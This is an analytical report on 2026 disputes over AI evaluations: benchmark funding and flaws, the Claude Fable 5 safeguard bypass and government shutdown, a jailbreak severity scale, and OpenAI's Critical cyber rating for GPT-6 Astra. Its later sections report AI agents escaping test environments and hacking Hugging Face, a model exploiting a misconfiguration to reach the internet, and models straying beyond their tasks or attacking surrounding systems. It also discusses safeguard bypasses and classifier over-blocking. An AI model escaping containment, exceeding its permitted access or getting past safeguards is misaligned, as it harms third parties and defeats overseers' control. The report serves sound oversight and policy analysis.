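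Epoch's ties to OpenAI made the o3 dispute worse. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, but Epoch did not disclose this until after OpenAI had announced o3's score. BusinessGhana reported that many of the academics who wrote problems for the test had not known OpenAI was involved. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch was withholding some problems as a check.

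A developer that pays for a test can gain from it without cheating. If its researchers have seen the problems, they know what kind of skill to work on, and the developer may also influence when results appear. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a score benefited from such knowledge. Epoch's lower result for o3 is some evidence that the money did not make Epoch lenient, but disclosure at the start would have spared Epoch much of the suspicion.

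ARC Prize also takes money and computing credits from AI laboratories. In its policy, it commits to naming all its donors and to giving sponsors no access to the private games and no say over when results appear. Staff and board members with an interest in a laboratory must stay out of decisions about its models. Three outside academics review the policy, though not individual results. These rules deal with the problems that hurt Epoch, but a milder one remains because ARC Prize, like other outside evaluators, relies on the laboratories for access to models before release.

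Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that a corrected version of FrontierMath had fixed errors in 42% of the problems. If the older sets contained the same errors, neither figure for o3 was as exact as it looked. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version of Tier 4, the hardest part, and Epoch has since declared the tier saturated. Only 43 problems remain in it, so the ten-point swing in Fable 5.1's score in OpenAI's launch post amounted to about four problems.

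### When the developer faults the test

OpenAI has also criticized tests that inflated or depressed every developer's scores. In SWE-bench, a model gets a real bug report from a software project and must repair the code, which is then tested. In August 2024 OpenAI published a screened version, SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI withdrew its support for that version in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

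OpenAI gave two reasons. Leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which inflated their scores, and many tests rejected correct repairs, which lowered them. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests. That share does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the problems most likely to be broken. The 82 or so faulty problems are about 16% of the full 500, and the unaudited problems may include more.

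Later in the year OpenAI also audited the successor, SWE-bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks were too strict, some too vague and some misleading.

A fault of this size lowers scores and distorts comparisons between models. Suppose no honest solution can pass the broken 30% of tasks. A model that solves 90% of the sound tasks then scores 63%, and one that solves 80% scores 56%, so a ten-point difference shrinks to seven. A model that has memorized the expected answers can pass the broken tasks too, and may outscore both. Evaluators cannot correct for this by adding a fixed amount to every score, because they do not know how much each model has memorized.

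OpenAI had something to gain from these audits, because it sells coding tools and a company whose model does badly on a test benefits if people stop using that test. But it was discrediting one test it had published and another it had recommended only months before. It also uses such results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, where a broken test could make a model look safely below a threshold.

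Both conclusions had some outside support. Epoch AI rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI did, after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, but that is a different defect and does not confirm the 30% figure. An anonymous programmer who claims to have checked every task in SWE-bench Pro estimated that 15–24% of them are unsolvable. The two estimates could both be right, since a task can be vague or misleading but still solvable.

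## Claude Fable 5: the US government and Anthropic on how serious a bypass was

In the AI disputes so far, the company decided what to do with its model, regardless of what others thought of the estimate, but in June 2026 the American government made that decision. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only days before. Anthropic thought the finding was minor, but the Commerce Department treated it as a threat to national security, and Anthropic had to shut the model off worldwide for almost three weeks.

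Most of the public record comes from Anthropic. Officials gave their side only in a few short statements and through unnamed sources, so readers have to infer what the government thought the bypass could do.

### Three days from release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the fullest account of the episode, describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and almost any human expert. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to prevent the public from using those skills.

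The safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to also block many harmless requests, so that someone who got slightly past them would still not get anything dangerous. It made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

On release day, Xander Davies, who leads the red team at Britain's AI Security Institute, said his testers had made "substantial progress" towards a universal bypass of the safeguards, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), they got malicious answers to single questions within hours. After two more days, they could sometimes make the model carry out several malicious steps in a row.

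The government acted on a different finding, which came from Amazon. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it stood to lose business from a shutdown. SiliconANGLE, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials and told them that his researchers had used Fable 5 to get "information that could be used in cyberattacks".

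Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined the administration's request to fix or withdraw Fable 5. A source familiar with Anthropic told *Fortune* that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* repeats that claim, but also reports that Amodei had argued in several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow. So he seems to have known about the bypass, though perhaps not that officials considered it grounds for an order.

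The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It used export controls, which restrict the technology that foreigners may receive, to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a newsletter account with a disclosed tie to Amazon's board, calls this the first time a government's intervention had led a company to suspend general access to a model.

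Export controls were a poor fit for the threat. They did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5, although an American criminal could use a bypass as easily as a foreign criminal could. They also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users did security work and had little need for a bypass. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, so caution also did harm, probably including some harm to security.

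### How much did the bypass add?

Both sides accepted that the underlying model was very good at hacking. They disagreed about how much the bypass let an attacker do that he could not already do with other tools. For any one task, this can be written as:

capability gain = P(success with the bypassed model) − P(success with the best tool already available)

Here P is the attacker's chance of success. If an attacker succeeds 90% of the time with the bypassed model and 85% of the time with a free tool, the gain is only five percentage points, even though 90% may look alarming by itself.

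The government's estimate was high, though nobody quantified it. CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) describes the claimed bypass as a way to give Fable "Mythos-level capabilities", but doesn't make clear whether the phrase came from officials. The White House feared disruptive cyberattacks, possibly on a large scale, according to The American Conservative's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*.

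Anthropic rated the seriousness of the bypass as close to zero. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the day of the order, said that the demonstration the company had reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Jassy's reported words fit either estimate, because information that helps an attacker may also be easy to get elsewhere.

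Anthropic had strong reasons to favour a low estimate of the bypass's severity. It had filed for a stock market listing days earlier, and its business customers had just lost its best model. It also argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That may be true, but it concerns how much danger should justify a recall and does not show that this bypass was harmless.

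The administration was already in conflict with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic was suing over the decision. No public evidence shows that this conflict influenced the June order, but outsiders can't rule it out, because the order gave no details of the security concern. Zafar (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* on 1 July that the Commerce Department had never explained the controls.

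### The test against weaker models

Anthropic tested its low estimate by giving other models the tasks in Amazon's report. In that report, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it lists for the exploit could produce the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

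This baseline comparison is the right kind of test for the disputed quantity. If an attacker can get the same result from a weaker model, Fable 5 gives him nothing new on that task. Kimi K2.7 is the most important model in the comparison. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* points out that it is open source, so no company can withdraw it from people who have downloaded it. The other seven belong to Anthropic and OpenAI, which could restrict them. A company that used only its own earlier models as the baseline could make each new release look safe by comparing it with the previous one.

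The results are evidence against the government's higher estimate, at least if that estimate was based on what Amazon had demonstrated. Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the bypass was "minor" at most, but admitted it knew very little about the details.

But the comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report, which were too easy to separate strong models from weak ones. Testing whether the bypass gave access to Mythos-level skills would require problems that Mythos 5 can solve and weaker models cannot. If the bypassed Fable 5 failed those problems, Anthropic's conclusion would be much more secure. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no such skills, but does not say in its account whether it ran this test.

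Anthropic also says only that the weaker models "could" do the tasks, not how often they succeeded. Suppose Fable 5 finds a flaw in nine runs out of ten and a weaker model finds it in one out of ten. Both could find it, but the weaker model would need about 22 runs to have a 90% chance of finding it at least once. Those runs might still be cheap, but an attacker would have the greater difficulty of telling correct reports from wrong ones, whereas a tester who already has Amazon's results knows what a correct answer looks like.

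Anthropic's description of the exploit code also seems inconsistent with its later list of what Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to "routine defensive cybersecurity work". But the list, published in July, puts exploit development under "high-risk dual use", and Anthropic said then that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The two statements may be compatible, since defenders also write small demonstrations to prove that a flaw is real. Still, Anthropic's list treats writing an exploit as more serious than finding a simple flaw, and the company had not mentioned the exploit in its statement of 12 June.

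The comparison also doesn't cover the British institute's finding, which was about getting past the safeguards in general. An official could accept that Amazon's examples were harmless and still worry that two teams had got past the safeguards so soon. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a universal bypass, despite thousands of hours of testing in which the US government had taken part before the launch.

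One way to assess this second worry is to estimate how much an attack would cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, describes testing four leading models under identical conditions to see what an attacker would have to spend to bypass each one reliably. A high cost reassures a government about ordinary criminals, but less about a hostile state.

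Few independent experts had seen the evidence. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* mentions that Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, said on a podcast that she had reviewed parts of the Amazon report. The rest had to rely on Anthropic's summary and press accounts. There was good reason to keep the technique secret, but Anthropic could have published each model's success rate without helping an attacker.

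### How the controls came off

After the order, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown and its policy chief Sarah Heck held emergency calls with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Both sides accepted that the government had no clear way to assess such an incident, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, a Ukrainian report based on one in *Politico*. Anthropic sent researchers to the Commerce Department. The programmer Simon Willison, citing Axios, names them as Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team; Dave Orr, its head of safeguards; and Nicholas Carlini.

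On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, to selected American organizations. Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress". Restoring that model first makes sense if the department was judging whether it trusted the users, but it doesn't show how serious officials now thought the bypass was. Officials lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

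Anthropic, Amazon and the government had meanwhile reviewed the evidence together. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought so even of the old ones, that supports Anthropic's view that the bypass was an isolated lapse. But a safeguard's strength determines how hard it is to bypass, not what an attacker gains by bypassing it. Anthropic gives no scores or methods for CAISI's tests. The Commerce Department had also imposed the controls and was negotiating their removal, so it, like Anthropic, could benefit from a favourable result.

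Anthropic also trained a new classifier to stop Amazon's technique, and says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified this figure, but Anthropic claims only that CAISI tested the safeguards. Even at 99%, someone would have a 50% chance of getting through within about 69 independent attempts. Anthropic responds that it monitors for misuse, and that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure applies to the technique in the report, and a new technique might succeed more often.

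In exchange, the classifier interrupts more ordinary programming. Anthropic does not give the rate. As a hypothetical example, if one request in 100,000 uses the technique and the classifier wrongly blocks one extra harmless request in 1,000, it would stop about 100 legitimate requests for every attack. After the relaunch, some users complained that coding tasks were more restricted and that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions.

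When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit, according to Anthropic's own test. If Anthropic's low estimate of the bypass's seriousness was right, the new classifier barely reduced what an attacker could do. It was more useful to the government, which could cite it when lifting the controls.

Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to have its own staff work beside the government's testers. It said it would report significant bypasses quickly and set aside computing power for government research. These promises may be useful for the next model, but they don't help determine how dangerous the June bypass was.

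The decision changed without any public agreement on the estimate, though officials may have reached a view in private. Anthropic still called the bypass minor. Lutnick said that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but did not say whether the decision changed because the first assessment had been wrong or because of the new safeguards.

By then the government was also involved in other releases. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

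### A scale for the next bypass

Anthropic concluded that companies and governments needed a common way to grade such findings. In July it published a draft scale, drawn up with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). CJS stands for "cyber jailbreak severity", a jailbreak being a bypass of this kind. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score four things:

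- *Capability gain* is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The assessors add up the scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for instance if there is no quick fix, but may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, they stop there and the finding is CJS-0.

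In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a founding member, released version 1.0 of a very similar framework. Tom's Hardware noted the resemblance in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* but could not confirm that Anthropic was involved. The Forum scores each of the four factors from 0 to 3 and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. The capability gain score limits how much the other three can change the rating. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

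Suppose a researcher spends heavily on computing and finds a way to make a guarded model detect flaws in database software that no other available tool can find. The model is still less capable than it would be without safeguards, so the finding scores 2 for capability gain on the Forum's scale. It scores 1 for breadth because the technique works on many databases but does only one kind of job. It scores 1 for ease of weaponization because an expert has to guide the technique, and 0 for discoverability because the technique was so expensive to find. The table tracks the finding over time.

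| Situation | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Total out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher reports it privately | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Someone posts the technique online | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| A free model can find the same flaws | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | None, because the gain is zero |

The guarded model behaves the same way in all three rows. Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same bypass would score zero today because any scanner detects the flaw.

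Measuring a bypass against current tools keeps companies from spending effort on bypasses that give attackers nothing new. But the baseline rises whenever somebody releases a more capable model with weak safeguards, so each new bypass could score close to zero even as the help available to attackers grows.

Simple addition can also give two very different bypasses the same total. A bypass that restores a model's full hacking ability, but that only a well-funded and patient team could find, might score 3, 3, 1 and 0, for a total of 7. A well-known trick that helps a little might score 1, 1, 2 and 3, which is also 7. A government worried about foreign intelligence services would fear the first much more. The Forum's special treatment of capability gain should help with this.

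Applying the scale to Fable 5 would have shown the two sides exactly where they disagreed. Anthropic's estimate would have put capability gain at zero, leaving nothing more to score. The higher estimate would have put it at 3, which the Forum defines as ability similar to that of a model without safeguards. Someone would still have to try the bypass on hard problems to find out which score is right, and the other side would have to trust the tester.

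Resilient Cyber objects that companies would maintain the scale others use to judge those companies' models. It would prefer an independent security body to run the scale, although its author helped found a rival scoring project at one such body, OWASP. It also points out that the scale ignores where a model is used. The same bypass is much more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

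Anthropic also opened a channel for reporting bypasses of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls the channel markedly more transparent than usual, because researchers don't have to sign a nondisclosure agreement and may publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. The channel covers only hacking, and Anthropic does not pay for reports.

Later in the year Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would also limit how the government could act on a high estimate. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which relays *Politico*'s reporting, the Commerce Department would have to go to a federal judge to suspend a model, and could do so only if the model posed an imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. To repeat the June order, the department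 would have to defend its estimate in court. The high threshold would also make it harder to stop a model while the evidence was still uncertain, as it was on 12 June.

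## GPT-6 Astra's cyber rating: deciding when a threshold cannot be ruled out

Officials decided what happened to Fable 5, but companies usually make such decisions themselves. In early August 2026, OpenAI could not tell whether its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI tightened security before it had an answer, rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released the model two days later with the strongest hacking features restricted.

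There is no public sign that OpenAI's evaluators and managers disagreed about Astra. But OpenAI's rules specify whose view would have prevailed if they had, and the case shows how a company can act on an estimate before finishing it.

### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI

OpenAI's evaluators start with automated tests. For each test, they choose in advance a score that suggests a model may have crossed a capability threshold. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as an assessment by human experts or an outside laboratory study. It also judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough.

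The group only gives advice. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. It can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words cannot "filibuster". In April 2025, *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article in *Obsolete*, identified the chair as Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years.

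The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the chief executive's decisions. It can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) added that the committee can delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns. OpenAI later restructured as a public benefit corporation, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware made it agree that directors would consider only its mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, in safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, considers this the most important of the 20 concessions the attorneys general won.

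An evaluator who is overruled has few options. Any employee can report a suspected violation of the framework and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. But a chief executive who rejects that recommendation is acting within the framework, so there may be no violation to report. The directors could still step in if they learned of the disagreement.

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, its evaluations in each risk category and its reasons for going ahead. It must also describe the safeguards for any model above High. It may redact or summarize these disclosures to protect safety or intellectual property. OpenAI does not promise to publish the advisory group's recommendation, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether the leadership followed it.

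OpenAI may also have changed who does the internal assessments. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), reports that the company dissolved its Preparedness team by mid-August and gave its duties to other groups. The entry has too little detail to show whether the evaluators became less independent.

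### A trust and a risk officer at Anthropic

Many companies are vaguer about who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks often did not make clear who had the final say or a veto. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and was the only company to document anything like an executive risk officer, a senior manager responsible for risk. The scores reflect what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do.

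Anthropic has since adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which relies heavily on published risk reports and lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review. A critical review could embarrass Anthropic's leaders, but it would not by itself stop a release. Compared with Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's rules as written give the board a clearer power to reverse a decision but let outsiders examine less of the reasoning.

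### A precautionary High rating and a complaint

By December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" cyber risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025). In February 2026 it took the precaution of treating GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity, the first model it had treated that way. A model reaches High if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

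OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The framework says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, "even in the absence of direct evidence". It gives this as an example of a safety margin OpenAI has used, and does not commit the company to doing the same for every model.

The precaution led to a complaint from a watchdog group, which claimed that OpenAI had broken California's new AI law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its own framework required. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this. The central disagreement was over how well the model could act on its own.

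Before OpenAI uses a model rated High in cybersecurity on a large scale internally, its framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, in which the model takes harmful actions nobody asked for. But OpenAI's description of the danger refers to hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. That phrase could mean that only High models with such autonomy need the safeguards, or it could merely describe one of the dangers, in which case every High model needs them.

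The stricter reading fits the text better because the list of required safeguards has no exception for models with little autonomy, and elsewhere OpenAI requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model at High or Critical. But one argument OpenAI accepts in such a report is that the model cannot act autonomously, if tests support this. A low estimate of autonomy could help OpenAI under either reading.

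OpenAI would still need good evidence for that estimate. It lists long-range autonomy as a "research category", a label it uses partly for abilities that nobody can yet measure rigorously. It had assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex might have dangerous hacking skills because it could not rule them out. Assuming without equally strong evidence that the model lacked autonomy would have shifted the burden of proof to anyone who claimed the model had it. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, but that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

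### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra had no part in the attack, but OpenAI was already under scrutiny when its evaluators began to worry about the new model.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's view of Astra | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
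| 18 August | Might meet Critical, on preliminary evidence | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | No new rating | Restarted the large training run under new requirements |
| 1 September | Critical | Announced limits on access to the strongest hacking features |
| 3 September | Critical | Released Astra |

OpenAI reached its initial conclusion after a few days of tests and expert assessments, and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also began monitoring Astra's reasoning in every setting where the model acted as an agent, including training, and planned tests with government agencies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the conclusion was not yet a Critical rating. In February OpenAI had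 applied the higher label while in doubt, but this time it tightened security without applying the higher one.

The label mattered because OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified which safeguards would be sufficient. OpenAI had not specified them in the 2025 version, but wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

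On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later it rated Astra Critical under the 2025 definition, and it does not appear to have published a new version since. The company described Astra's new safeguards in some detail and concluded that they reduced the risk enough for release. Without a published standard for Critical, outsiders cannot check whether the company met its condition for continuing development.

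The pause delayed staff's work. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, saying that staff could not proceed with their work until training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

By September OpenAI had much better evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. It also took full control of a well-protected operating system, starting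 from an ordinary user's account.

These results are alarming, but OpenAI still had to use judgment to rate Astra Critical. A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI's published examples cover only a few systems, and it does not say exactly how much the experts contributed. The company may have had further evidence, or it may again have chosen the higher rating because underrating the model would be a worse mistake than overrating it. The rating also has some commercial upside, since security customers can take it as a sign that Astra is very good at finding flaws.

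OpenAI initially limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other protections, such as classifiers, may stop some of the requests it does not refuse.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user might be able to review the action and continue, but a developer's task running through OpenAI's API would stop.

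### How much doubt justifies a restriction?

"Cannot rule out" could describe a 2% chance that a model has crossed a threshold or a 40% chance. How large the chance must be before a company should act depends on how harmful it would be to act unnecessarily and how harmful it would be to fail to act when the model has crossed the threshold.

Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Let *D* be the cost of restricting the model needlessly, and *M* the cost of missing a real danger. If the company restricts the model, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*D*, because the restriction is wasted only if the model is safe. If it releases the model without restrictions, the expected cost is *pM*. Restricting is cheaper when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, which gives:

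p > D / (D + M)

If missing a danger is 50 times as bad as restricting a model needlessly, the company should restrict the model when the chance that it is dangerous is above 1/51, or about 2%. It should therefore restrict the model even if it is 95% sure that the model is safe, because that leaves a 5% chance of danger.

Suppose an evaluator and a product manager both put the chance that the model has reached the threshold at 5%. The evaluator thinks a missed danger would be 50 times as bad as a needless restriction, which means restricting the model if the chance is above 2%, and so wants to restrict it. The product manager thinks a missed danger would be nine times as bad, which raises the cut-off to 10%, and so wants to release it. More tests that confirmed the 5% would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree about what the model can do.

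If one person puts the chance at 3% and another at 40%, but both accept the 2% cut-off, they can still agree to restrict the model without settling what it can do.

A short delay usually does less harm than a lasting restriction. If waiting a few weeks for more tests does a tenth as much harm, *M* is 500 times *D* and the cut-off drops to about 0.2%. A pause can therefore make sense at a probability far too low to justify limiting the product permanently. OpenAI reached the Critical rating 25 days after its announcement about Astra.

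Few tests can show that the chance of a danger is below a very low cut-off. The lowest answer in Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 covered everything below 50%, so the survey could not have shown that the chance was under 2%. A company that could never show the chance was below its cut-off would have to restrict every new model, even if most were harmless.

The formula also assumes that restrictions prevent all the harm. If they prevent only a share *e* of it, the cut-off becomes *D*/(*D* + *eM*). If *M* is 50 times *D* and restrictions prevent half the harm, the cut-off is about 4%.

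People can also disagree about whose losses to count. A needless restriction mostly hurts the company and its customers, while a cyberattack may hurt people who have never used the model. If a company counted only a tenth of the harm from a missed danger, its cut-off for restricting a model would rise from 2% to about 17%. It would then release a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, which it would have restricted if it had counted all the harm.

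OpenAI has not published a figure for *p*, *D* or *M*, so outsiders cannot work out its cut-off. This is not unusual. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" in their frameworks without saying how to measure them.

### Pressure to release, and a model held back

In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led its preparedness work, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automated tests can be much faster, but hurried evaluators have less time to investigate odd results, so they are likely to be less sure of their conclusions.

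The effect of that doubt depends on who has the burden of proof. Cutting tests short makes a restriction less likely if the company restricts a model only after evaluators have shown it is dangerous, but more likely if the company restricts the model unless evaluators can rule the danger out. A precautionary rule therefore reduces the benefit of rushing, provided the leadership follows it.

OpenAI later shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. The model had gone beyond the scope of its tasks, according to a headline summary on the site that published ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites it as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

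This is good evidence that internal findings can stop a release at OpenAI. But OpenAI cited the model's behaviour, not a new estimate of its abilities. OpenAI had already released Astra at Critical, partly because the model seemed to stay within its limits. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. A successor that strayed from its tasks would have weakened that part of the case for release.

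OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to be careful. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access by exploiting a network misconfiguration. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's account. After two such incidents, releasing a model that ignored its limits would have been hard to defend. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a borderline result in a year without such incidents.

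Anthropic moved in the other direction in February 2026, when it removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its argument about less careful rivals implies that *e* in the formula is small, because a pause prevents little harm if a rival soon releases an equally dangerous model. If a restriction prevents only a fifth of the harm, the 2% cut-off rises to about 9%.

OpenAI has a narrower exception for competition, which lets it lower its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that a rival released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Even so, Stelling and colleagues warn that companies which measure risk against their competitors could weaken their standards together.

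Anthropic can still choose to pause. But an evaluator who wants it to pause can no longer cite a written pledge, and has to persuade the leadership that the benefits of pausing outweigh the drawbacks.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The suit also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive.

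Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents, but that figure does not refer to 80 confirmed cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

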